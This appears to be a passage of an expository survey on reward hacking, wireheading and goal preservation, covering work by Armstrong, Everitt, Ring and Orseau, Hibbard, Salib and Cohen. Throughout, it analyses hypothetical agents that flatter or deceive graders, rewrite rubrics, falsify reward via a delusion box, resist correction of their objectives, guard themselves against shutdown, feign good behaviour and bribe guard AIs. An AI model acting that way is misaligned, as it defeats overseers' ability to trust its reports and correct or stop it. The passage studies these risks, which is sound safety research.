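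Armstrong defines wireheading as manipulating a "narrow measurement channel" instead of moving towards the goal, so that the channel no longer measures the goal. The channel must be small compared with what it measures. A barometer under a dome still measures the pressure around it correctly, but that pressure no longer indicates the state of the atmosphere. In the terms used here, enclosing the barometer is input tampering, and the carbon dioxide plan is specification gaming. Armstrong accepts that there is no sharp boundary, because the domes could grow and merge until they enclosed the planet. One commenter replies that a real agent might never build medium-sized domes, since no reasonably simple goal would make them the best choice. If so, the lack of a sharp boundary may matter less in practice than it seems to.

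The definition also depends on what the designers want. Armstrong points out that if designers care only about the score in a game, an agent that raises the score by any means is pursuing the right objective. This is why the loopholes Eurisko found in Traveller pleased Lenat.

An agent that flatters its human grader may be gaming the specification or tampering with its reward. If the grader has always had a weakness for compliments, the agent is gaming a flawed evaluator. If months of flattery make the grader more lenient towards everything, the agent has changed the evaluator, which is tampering. One could test for tampering by giving the grader an honest report from someone else and checking whether the mark has shifted. Everitt and colleagues cite the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If that is true, and the algorithms are supposed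 to provide useful content, they already tamper with their reward process.

Flattering reports cannot make a judge model more lenient over time if its weights are fixed and it has no memory of earlier reports. But if the company later trains a new judge on the old one's marks, those reports could make the new judge more lenient. The agent would then have influenced its evaluator without opening any files.

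Deceiving a grader is harder to classify than flattering one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. They call this specification gaming caused by faulty human feedback. But Everitt and colleagues count putting a picture in front of a camera as input tampering, and a hand in the same place has much the same effect.

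Reward hacking is also hard to classify when an agent chooses its own tasks. Suppose the research agent averages 60 marks on hard questions and 95 on easy ones. It can raise its overall average from 77.5 to 91.5 by increasing the share of easy questions from half to nine in ten, without getting better at either kind. If the company told it to choose any questions it liked, this is gaming, because the instructions didn't require difficult or useful ones. If the questions were meant to be a fair sample of what staff need, the agent has falsified the measurement. Krakovna and colleagues give a related example of a traffic system that nudges users towards destinations that are easier to reach. They count this as tampering because the system satisfies users' preferences partly by changing them.

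### Disagreements over the terms

The researchers who developed these terms use them inconsistently. For Krakovna and colleagues, specification gaming includes reward tampering, because a specification the agent can alter is faulty. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering, but also call input tampering a type of gaming. Everitt, Krakovna and Ramana Kumar co-wrote both works. A commenter on Armstrong's post makes reward hacking the general term and divides it into gaming and tampering, which is the scheme used here. Rogero uses "reward hack" for any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores well, from the boat going in circles to attacks on the tests. The meaning of "wireheading" also varies. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* uses it for an agent's interference in how people provide its reward, even if the agent never touches its own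 code.

Skalse and colleagues call the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise". In principle, a reward function that could detect the effects of tampering could penalise every form of it, and an agent that tampered anyway would be exploiting a gap in that function. Everitt and colleagues likewise accept that identifying reward function tampering requires first deciding which part of the environment is the reward function and what the agent should leave alone. For a working system, engineers can decide this by listing the files, data and people that the agent must not influence, and tampering then means influencing anything on the list.

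*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) defines wireheading as an agent corrupting its own internal structure to get maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal. The agent might alter the reward signal, the reward function, its observations, its beliefs, or the procedures that produce them. But the paper's formal definition covers any agent that acts on these parts, and Majha, Sarkar and Zagami concede that it may include welcome changes, such as a better way of collecting data. Forbidding all changes to these parts would make the agent more predictable but limit how far it could improve itself.

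Majha and colleagues also conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming are the only possible kinds of misalignment, meaning conflict between an agent's goals and its designers' goals. They classify the boat race as specification gaming. The conjecture is plausible for the agents they study, which are idealised planners that maximise reward by definition. If such an agent goes wrong, either its designers chose the reward badly or the agent interfered with it.

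The conjecture fails for agents that learn their goals. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent receives correct rewards in training but learns a different goal that happens to earn the same rewards there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following despite repeated penalties, so it was neither gaming its reward nor tampering with it.

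## Would an agent choose to rewrite its own objective?

An agent that can edit its own objective can replace it with one that it satisfies by doing nothing, without needing to please the evaluator or alter the rubric. Premise 5 of the thought experiment is that the system's criteria for judging changes to itself don't count against this shortcut. Yudkowsky replied in 2001 that an AI would use its existing goals to judge a broken goal system, and would reject it. Other researchers have made the same case with a general argument and with theorems that show which kinds of agent it applies to.

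### The goal-preservation argument

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It then works against what it used to value. An agent that foresaw this would refuse the change, and Omohundro argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would protect its goals in this way.

The argument assumes that the agent chooses actions for their expected consequences and treats rewriting itself as one more action. The agent must be able to predict that after a rewrite it would pursue the new objective instead of the current one, and it must rank the futures it predicts by its current objective. Finally, pursuing the new objective must achieve less of the current one, which is usually true because effort spent on one goal is not available for another. If these conditions hold, the agent will refuse to replace its objective,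 however easy the new one would be to satisfy.

Whether an agent would rewrite its own objective depends mostly on which objective it uses to judge the change. In *current-objective evaluation*, it uses the one it holds now. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's example, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he refuses it because he does not want anyone killed. He might be content as a murderer afterwards, but that does not affect his decision.

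Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. Less advanced systems can lack them. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat, who recalled often arriving in the morning to find Eurisko "dead". During the night, the program had changed the rules it used for judging its work so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and it then met the new standard by doing nothing. Lenat's account doesn't suggest that Eurisko compared the new standard with the old one before adopting it.

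An agent can also preserve its goal and still have the wrong one. Omohundro points out that a chess machine whose utility function refers to its count of wins can raise the count directly, without changing the function. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler says that to resist wireheading, an agent must judge changes to its goals by its current goals, and those goals must accurately represent what it should bring about. Tyler considers the second condition harder, and the goal-preservation argument helps only with the first.

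### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. The agent acts in a series of periods. In period t it takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which is everything it observes in that period. The history hₜ lists all actions and percepts up to the end of period t. A utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these numbers up over time. It also discounts the future, multiplying the utility of a period k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. No future can therefore be worth more than

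1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Self-modification enters the model as part of the action:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁).

The first part, ǎₜ, affects the world, such as by moving a chess piece. The second part is the utility function the agent will have in the next period. To keep its current utility function, the agent sets uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. Everitt and colleagues let the agent adopt any utility function at any time, which gives it more power over itself than a real system would have. They also assume that rewriting does not itself affect the environment or the output of any utility function, so the agent is not penalized just for modifying itself. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy instead of its next utility function.

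The agent needs some way to value the futures that its actions lead to, and Everitt and colleagues compare three. A *hedonistic* agent scores each period by the utility function it will have adopted by the end of that period. It maximises

E[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ·uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²·uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …],

where E is the average over possible percepts, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. *Ignorant* and *realistic* agents score every period by the utility function they have now, so both maximise

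E[uₜ(hₜ) + γ·uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²·uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …].

The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself, while the realistic agent predicts the actions that its modified self would choose.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt a utility function that assigns 1 to everything, which gives it the highest possible expected total, 1/(1 − γ). In their example, an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface finds a bug that lets it type a command to reset its own utility function to 1. A hedonistic agent would use the bug even if it correctly predicted how badly it would play afterwards, because it scores that play by the new function.

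The ignorant agent gives a plan the same value whether or not the plan includes rewriting its goal. It therefore has no motive either to replace the goal or to avoid replacing it, and may ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect this problem in agents whose designers treated them as separate from their environment.

The theorem about realistic agents states goal preservation formally. If the agent's first policy is optimal under its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally under that function in any situation the agent actually reaches. The proof considers one period at a time. If a possible successor would act badly after even one possible percept, its expected utility is lower than that of a successor without the flaw, because the agent gives every percept some probability. The agent therefore rejects the flawed successor, and the same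 reasoning applies in the next period. A successor might still act badly in situations that its own choices rule out, but this does no harm because those situations never occur.

Suppose an agent has 100 periods in which to work. Its utility function gives one point for each solved task, and it solves one task per period. Before starting, it can switch to a function that gives it 1,000 points per period for nothing. It would then have no reason to solve tasks, so assume that it stops. With no discounting, the three agents value the options as follows:

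| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 100,000 | Replace | 0 |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either | 100 or 0 |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Keep | 100 |

The ignorant agent and the realistic agent both count only the tasks they solve. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to keep solving them after the switch. The realistic agent sees that it would solve none, so even an offer of a million points per period would not change its decision.

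Realistic agents accept some changes. If a rewrite let the agent solve two tasks per period, the realistic agent would value it at 200 and accept. The ignorant agent would be indifferent to this too, because it expects to carry on as before. If a new utility function gave two points per task instead of one, the hedonistic agent would adopt it to double its score. The realistic agent would expect 100 tasks either way, so it might accept or refuse, and either choice would be harmless.

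The research agent, which keeps any edit that raises its average mark, behaves like a hedonistic agent when it edits its rubric. It compares marks under the old rubric with marks under the new one, so it counts a rubric that gives every report 100 as an improvement. Whether trained systems have utility functions to preserve is a separate question.

### Proof before rewriting

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving program with an especially strict form of current-objective evaluation. The program starts with a problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. The searcher generates possible rewrites along with proofs about them. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving a theorem of the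 form

u(switch now) > u(carry on),

where both sides use the present utility function. Carrying on includes searching for other rewrites, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better one would be worse. Schmidhuber argues that this prevents an apparently useful change from leading to destructive ones later, because the proof must take into account how the first change affects all later ones.

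The machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. In the 100-period case, it would have to prove that awarding itself 1,000 points per period leads to more solved tasks. This is false, so the machine cannot prove it from true axioms.

The proof requirement also forces the machine to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss many provable ones too. Ignoring these improvements may slow the machine's progress, but it does not endanger the goal.

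A bigger problem is that the machine can only protect the goal it has. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future rewards, which reach the machine as inputs. He mentions "uninteresting" environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating, as quickly as possible, one action that activates its pleasure centre. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The machine would then be useless without having violated its objective, because the objective fails Tyler's second condition.

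Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a similar result for agents that calculate expected utility instead of searching for proofs. Hibbard had proposed basing an agent's utility on a learned model of the world, so that it would not deceive itself, and wanted to know whether it might rewrite itself to get round this. In Hibbard's model, a policy π looks at the history h and selects both an action a′ and the policy π′ to use next. Its value is

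v(π, h) = u(h) + γ·v(π′, ha′),

where ha′ is the history followed by the action. The agent chooses the action and policy with the highest value, and changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better.

Hibbard proves that this agent never changes its policy. If another policy were strictly better after some history, it would have to be strictly better after at least one possible next observation. But the agent already picks the best available action and policy after every observation, so no such policy can exist. The proof assumes a constant discount rate and an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program.

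Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result depends on the rule that the agent stays as it is when two options tie. His result shows that one optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged. Ignorant agents have such a policy too, but they also have optimal policies that ruin them. The theorem about realistic agents covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

### Agents that make mistakes

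These theorems apply to agents that calculate perfectly, but Yampolskiy objects that no real agent can perfectly predict the consequences of modifying itself. A real Gandhi who found a pill would not know what it did. Yampolskiy imagines an agent that judges changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy. At that accuracy, a superintelligent machine that makes trillions of decisions per second would make mistakes as soon as someone turned it on.

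This calculation exaggerates the danger, because few of those decisions would be about changing the reward function. Some of the errors would be rejections of good changes, and rejecting a change leaves the goal intact. An agent can also reject any change it is unsure about.

But an agent that maximises expected utility under its current objective will sometimes accept a change that puts that objective at risk. Suppose a rewrite would let the agent solve 120 tasks instead of 100, but has a 1% chance of destroying its objective so that it solves none. The expected result is 118.8 tasks, so a realistic agent accepts. It would accept even a 16% chance of that outcome, since 0.84 × 120 is 100.8. If it took a hundred independent 1% risks, each worth taking, its objective would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all (0.99¹⁰⁰).

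Yampolskiy also argues that the value of a change depends on how far ahead the agent looks. For example, an agent that considers only the next 50 periods would accept a rewrite that doubled its output for 50 periods and destroyed its objective in the 51st.

Yampolskiy's last objection is that an agent that fully understood its own design might decide that its real aim was to fulfil goals in general, and then give itself easier ones. This describes a hedonistic agent. A realistic agent could understand its design equally well and still refuse, because easier goals would not get more tasks solved. Whether the objection applies therefore depends on which kind of agent designers build, and Everitt and colleagues think that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build hedonistic or ignorant ones.

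Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model to calculate how much damage different imperfections can do. They first consider an agent that makes slightly bad choices, whose expected total always falls short of the best possible one by at most ε. If it cannot modify itself, its shortfall stays within ε at every later time. If it can, the expected shortfall by period t can be as large as

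min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The shortfall can grow because the agent discounts the future. In the first period, it counts a loss of δ in period t as only γᵗ⁻¹·δ. An agent that overlooks a loss of ε today may choose a successor that loses ε/γᵗ⁻¹ in period t. For example, if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the best possible future is worth 10. In the worst case, the shortfall reaches about 0.1 after 22 periods, 1 after 44, and the full 10 by 66. If γ is 0.99, each tenfold increase takes about 229 periods.

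Imperfect knowledge causes only a limited loss. Suppose an agent always makes the best choice according to its own utility function, but that function differs from the correct one by up to ε in each period. Tětek and colleagues prove that the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in the example with γ = 0.9, however long it runs. They find similar fixed limits for agents with mistaken beliefs about the world or the wrong discount rate. These agents refuse any rewrite that looks worse by their own slightly mistaken standards, so their errors do not grow.

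Tětek and colleagues do not expect every imperfect agent to deteriorate this badly. Their figures are worst cases, in which the agent has unlimited power over itself and nobody corrects it. They leave open whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to modify itself. But any real system will sometimes choose badly, so the guarantee that Everitt and colleagues proved for perfect agents does not cover it.

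Even an error that never grows can be a serious problem if the agent defends it. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist when its designers try to correct a badly specified utility function. Suppose the designers of the 100-period agent wanted it to solve useful tasks but gave it a function that counts all tasks. If they try to replace the function, the agent predicts that it will solve fewer tasks, which is the same reason it has to refuse an offer of 1,000 points per period for nothing.

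A realistic agent may also choose to stop learning. If its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned more about their wishes, the agent would prefer to keep the original function. It may remove code that makes it try unfamiliar actions, since this exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

### Objectives that recommend their own replacement

Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation. The first is a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for the time its stored utility function has the value zero. The second is a utility function that takes up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting the parts it never expects to use. Omohundro considers both unlikely in practice. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent may deter attacks by giving itself a desire for revenge and letting others see it.

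Suppose a rival might seize half the computers of the 100-period agent, which would leave the agent able to solve only 50 tasks. Retaliating would reduce that to 40, so the agent would not retaliate, and the rival knows this. The agent could add 20 points for retaliation to its utility function. After an attack, retaliating would then be worth 60 points and doing nothing 50. A rival that can read the new function and fears retaliation stays away, and the agent solves all 100 tasks. The agent therefore scores higher on its old utility function by replacing it.

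This exception doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment does not respond to modifications. Hibbard likewise assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program. The exception depends on other agents that can see the utility function, or infer it from behaviour, and react to it. An agent with no such rivals or partners has no reason to make this kind of change. Even an agent that has them would usually prefer to pretend to have changed, if it could convince them.

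A change like this can also lead to further changes that are worse by the original objective. Suppose the agent wins an ally by agreeing to value the ally's goal, collecting datasets, as much as its own. Its new function gives half a point for each task or dataset. The alliance produces 120 tasks and 120 datasets, which is better than 100 tasks by the original function. A third party then offers 300 datasets if the agent gives up tasks. Under the new function, this offer is worth 150 points and the alliance 120, so the agent accepts and solves no tasks. An agent that foresaw this could have added a rule that any later change must also satisfy its original function, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

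These changes show that judging each change by the current objective doesn't always preserve that objective, especially when an agent makes several changes in a row. None of them gives the agent points without doing the work.

### Why an agent might decline to improve itself

Omohundro thinks trying to stop intelligent systems from improving themselves is hopeless, because they will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues instead that an AI that wants to preserve its goals may have good reason not to create a more capable successor, because the successor might have different goals.

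Salib, a law professor, considers an AI that makes paperclips and is thinking of building a better version of itself. If it copies its objective function into the new version, and that function rewards each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same metal, and the newer one will probably win.

An AI could give its new version the same objective function, but the new version might still learn a different goal from it. In Salib's example, the first AI came to value bending metal into paperclips because that earned reward in training. The second discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but the first AI sees the upgrade as a disaster because it values bending. Both AIs show goal misgeneralisation. To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find that goal among billions of weights, which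 human researchers cannot reliably do either.

An AI's decision also depends on the order in which it gains three abilities, according to Salib: to improve itself, to recognise the risk in doing so, and to align its successors with its own goals. An AI that can align its successors before it recognises the risk has no reason to pause, but one that recognises the risk first will stop improving itself until it has solved alignment. Salib considers the second case much more likely, since solving alignment requires understanding the risk. If AIs had their way, AI progress would then stall for a time at roughly human level. Competition might still push them to improve themselves, but Salib argues that they could cooperate to prevent this more easily than humans can.

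AI systems already help to build their successors, but this is weak evidence for or against Salib's prediction, because people decide whether to train the next model. Salib's argument also applies only to agents that judge a successor by their present goals. An agent that compares versions by their scores would accept any higher-scoring upgrade.

Even a realistic agent might take the risk if the upgrade were good enough. If an upgrade had a 50% chance of preserving the goal, the agent would accept it only if it more than doubled output. At 99%, a gain of just over 1% would be enough. Salib and Omohundro therefore disagree mainly about how well an AI could predict or control its successor's goals. That may depend on the kind of upgrade. Salib considers training a new model much riskier than adding faster hardware, which he rates as fairly low risk, though it might still lead to new goals.

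## Falsifying the reward signal, and what the agent does afterwards

The theorems about goal preservation don't rule out an agent that controls the information its objective depends on, as the chess machine does when it raises its own count of wins. Such an agent can raise its score without doing the work (premise 2) or changing its goals.

The harm from falsifying the reward signal depends on what the agent does next. If it stops working, its owners lose only the use of a machine, but the danger is greater if it starts to guard its supply of reward against anyone who might interrupt it, since that may include its owners.

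### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem with a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite what it perceives. They call it the *delusion box*. Their agents resemble AIXI, in that they consider every computer program that might be producing their observations and give each one a probability. Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, where the work happens, and the box, which sits between that environment and the agent. Each step then goes like this:

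1. The agent sends out an action with two parts, an ordinary action a and a program d for the box to run.
2. The inner environment receives a and responds with a true observation oᵉ.
3. The box runs the program on the true observation and passes the result, o = d(oᵉ), to the agent.
4. The agent calculates its utility from the history of what it has received, and chooses its next action.

At first the program changes nothing, so the agent's observations are accurate. The inner environment has no access to the program, so using the box has no side effects there. The agent must discover the box by exploring, and Ring and Orseau assume that it explores until P, its estimate of the probability that the box exists, is high enough for their argument to hold. For the research agent, the box could be any code that handles the mark between the judge and the agent.

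A *reward-seeking* agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It can program the box to replace the reward with 1 at every step. Using the box is then worth at least P per step. Suppose the agent would earn an average reward of r by honest work if the box exists, and allow it a perfect 1 if the box does not. Honest work is then worth at most P·r + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box by the time

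P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that earns 0.5 by working will switch to falsifying its reward once it is about 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will switch at about 91%. Earning more from work therefore delays the switch but does not prevent it. The agent needs to falsify only the reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else.

The *goal-seeking* agent earns one point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the point loses half its value with each step of delay. The agent will use the box to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If reaching the real goal takes ten steps and the shortest such sequence takes three, the real goal is worth 1/1,024 of a point and the box is worth P/8, where P is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. The agent should therefore use the box even if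 P is only 1%.

A *prediction-seeking* agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It keeps making wrong predictions about the real world, so it programs the delusion box to output something predictable, such as endless zeros. It learns to do this early because, as Ring and Orseau point out, an agent makes fewer mistakes in learning that its world contains a delusion box than in learning exactly which world it is in, and it has no reason to learn more once it can make every prediction come true.

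Only the *knowledge-seeking* agent mostly avoids the box. Its utility rises as it rules out possible worlds, and it learns most from observations it did not expect. The box can show the agent only the output of a program the agent wrote, so it learns nothing there about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

That conclusion seems too strong. An agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its surroundings has no particular reason to answer questions from a company's staff, or to spare anything it could learn from by taking it apart. Hibbard objects that this agent's utility function is too specialised for the variety of agents people will want to build. He also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, which is why they label them "arguments".

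The other three agents use the box because they calculate utility from observations alone, and the box lets them choose their observations. Ring and Orseau remark that careful self-modification, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, would not prevent an agent from using the box.

### Hibbard's remedy: utility over a model of the world

Hibbard starts from his own motives. He wants his dogs to be happy, and when they are out of sight he judges from memory and the silence that they are resting in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy that wish, because he would know it was a film. He therefore proposes that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the state of the world according to that model.

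Let h be the agent's history of actions and observations, q the model it has learned, and z a possible history of the world's hidden states. A *model-based utility function* gives the history the value

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z),

summing over the hidden histories. The agent asks how likely each state of the world is, given everything it has done and seen, and how good that state would be. Its own actions count as evidence too. If it has just told the box to display happy dogs, the display says nothing about the dogs.

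The simpler of Hibbard's two worked examples has one hidden variable, which one can picture as a lamp in another room. The lamp is set at random to on or off every four steps. A sensor shows the agent the lamp's state, but the agent can switch on a delusion box to make the sensor show whatever the agent chooses. The agent's utility is 1 when it has correctly predicted the lamp's next state, and 0 otherwise.

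With the box off, the agent always gets three predictions in every four right, because the lamp does not change. It gets the remaining one right half the time. Its average utility is

(3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

If the agent leaves the box on, it can no longer tell whether the lamp is lit and has to guess every time, scoring 0.5 on average, so it leaves the box off. An agent that scored its predictions against the sensor would leave the box on, because it could make the sensor show "on", predict "on", and score a perfect 1 whether or not the lamp was lit.

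The agent first has to learn that the lamp and the sensor are separate. Hibbard gives it a training period in which a different utility function rewards it for learning. Suppose it sees the lamp change, uses the box to flip the sensor for a step or two, and then turns the box off. The sensor returns to its earlier reading. Something other than the sensor must have stored that information, so the simplest accurate model contains a lamp.

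The remedy gives the agent a reason to observe the world only when doing so helps. In this example, it needs to check the lamp once every four steps and could use the box in between without losing anything. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on further observation. Such an agent would also gain nothing from the box.

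The remedy requires designers to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must describe something that the agent can later match to part of that model. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find John Smith in its model, and then his health. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching. Designers cannot write such a function if they know nothing about the environment, but Hibbard thinks they know enough about the physical world for the method to work there.

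The agent's model also has to be accurate. Hibbard accepts this in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), but argues that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

A wrong match is more worrying than no match. If "the state of the lamp" came to mean the sensor reading in the agent's model, the agent would turn on the box and score 1, even though its model of the world was perfectly accurate. Hibbard's two examples avoid this because the descriptions are simple and each fits exactly one variable. He acknowledges that they do not prove that any broad class of agents avoids deluding itself. An agent that must work out from experience what its reward stands for may naturally arrive at the wrong match.

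### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

Bach joked about AIs that would rather hack their rewards than work, and some people have seriously concluded that hackable rewards are a safeguard. They argue that a machine has to become superintelligent through training, where it gains intelligence because intelligence brings more reward. Once it can take the reward directly, extra intelligence brings no more reward, so it should stop improving well before it becomes dangerous.

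On this view, some safety research could do harm, because closing the easiest shortcuts forces an AI to become more capable before it can reach its reward. Moderate progress on safety might therefore be more dangerous than very little. In one variant, designers would use reward hacking as a deliberate safeguard by protecting the reward function with a problem of known difficulty, such as breaking a cipher. An AI that became more capable than intended would solve the problem, give itself the maximum reward and stop. Its attempts might also produce some useful mathematics.

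The argument has an obvious weakness, which is that companies build AI systems to do work. A developer whose machine falls idle will switch it off, fix the shortcut and train another, whether or not safety researchers have studied the problem. Developers therefore learn from each idle machine which shortcut to close next.

The argument also assumes that nothing threatens an AI's reward once the AI has hacked it. If its owners are likely to switch it off, its reward is not secure. A defender of the safety valve can reply that the AI might also hack its expectations so that it predicts certain survival, which would be far easier than protecting itself. But an agent that plans ahead judges this hack by its current expectations. It can predict that changing its forecast will not stop anyone from switching it off, so the hack has no value to it.

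### From reward-seeker to survivor

Ring and Orseau reach the opposite conclusion in the second half of their paper, where they make their agents mortal by letting the environment read and rewrite the agents' code. The agent's action now has three parts: a program for the box, an action in the world and the code it intends to run next, which the environment may replace.

For comparison, they define a *survival agent*, which earns 1 for every step in which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a simple case in which the reward-seeker's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show zero reward. The original code uses the box to give itself a reward of 1, so the reward-seeker earns 1 while that code survives and 0 if the simpleton replaces it. The best policy for the reward-seeker is therefore also the best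 policy for the survival agent.

The result covers agents that already know how their environment works, though Ring and Orseau expect the same of agents that have to learn. Despite the name, a survival agent might do almost nothing in a safe environment. Ring and Orseau describe one environment that deletes the agent's code for a single step whenever the agent tries a certain action. After enough experience, the agent never tries that action again, even if the danger has passed, and an observer might mistake it for an idle agent.

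Like the reward-seeker, the prediction-seeker needs its code to survive, but it cannot see danger coming because it has replaced all its observations with its own predictions. If it looks at the world, it will make prediction errors. The reward-seeker can give itself full reward and still watch for threats.

A planner that expects to tamper later also has a reason to act differently now. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the mere possibility of future reward tampering would give an agent that maximises its long-run reward a strong interest in preserving itself and deceiving people. It might even ignore its current rewards and do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion. Such an agent would look well behaved while it was too weak to act otherwise.

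### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022), argues that a sufficiently advanced reward-seeker would probably try to take control of the world to secure its reward. Cohen explained the reasoning in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

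The argument begins with a magic box that correctly displays, as a number from 0 to 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. This box, which is unrelated to the delusion box, removes any doubt about whether the designers have chosen the right measure. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent doesn't know how the world works and must learn which actions raise its reward.

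Two explanations fit the agent's experience so far: the *distal* model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* model, in which reward equals the number the camera records. The agent cannot yet tell which is right because nothing has ever come between the camera and the box.

Cohen then makes six assumptions. The first is that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Some agents don't need such hypotheses because they are trained for only one narrow task. But an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what earns points in each one, and Cohen expects the same of agents that do a wide range of economically valuable work.

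Cohen also assumes that the agent will plan rationally under uncertainty, so it will seek information when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks of getting it. Cohen does not think this is inevitable and has designed an agent that violates the assumption, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

Next, the agent must not consider the proximal model far less likely than the distal one. A program that has only ever played chess doesn't meet this condition, because the distal model ("I get reward for winning") is much simpler than the proximal one ("I am software on a planet called Earth, and I get reward when a computer there records a win"). But an agent whose job already requires it to understand cameras, computers and people needs little extra to represent the proximal model.

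The agent must also be able to test the two models with little effort. It could arrange for someone to hold a card with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will follow the card, because the software receives only what the camera sees, and this shows that the distal model is wrong. The agent has then correctly inferred from an experiment the same match that would have been an error under Hibbard's remedy. From then on, it tries to control what the camera sees.

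The last two assumptions are that an agent able to act in enough ways could probably find some way to gain lasting control over its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people who tried to stop it. People would have a reason to try, since they need energy to grow food and the agent would always have some use for more energy to protect its reward. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers concluded that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

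One of the interviewers asked Cohen why the agent would not simply change the memory cell that stores its reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that it might well do so, but that it would gain little from the change alone, because people would notice and shut the machine down. The agent would also need to protect the altered memory cell, so it would still have a reason to take over.

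Another proposal is to have several AI systems guard one another. Cohen thinks this would fail, because the most capable agent could offer all the guards maximum reward forever in return for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse.

Designers could also try to make the agent reject the proximal model by showing it misleading numbers and pressing a button that means "this one doesn't count". But the agent could then conclude that its reward equals the number the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is more complicated than the original, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough such complications could make an agent dismiss it.

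The argument depends mostly on its assumptions about power. An agent that wants to control its reward would take over the world only if it could win, and Cohen accepts that agents this capable might be decades away. Cohen also doubts that weaker agents would cause a smaller version of the same catastrophe, because people would turn off an agent that misbehaved without winning, and it would lose its reward. This makes the argument hard to test on present systems, since a weak agent of the kind it describes should cause no trouble.

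An agent that settled on the distal model could also do harm. It would try to make the world as good as possible by the box's measure, and Cohen notes that it might seek power to ensure that result.

### Bounds, horizons and remaining risk

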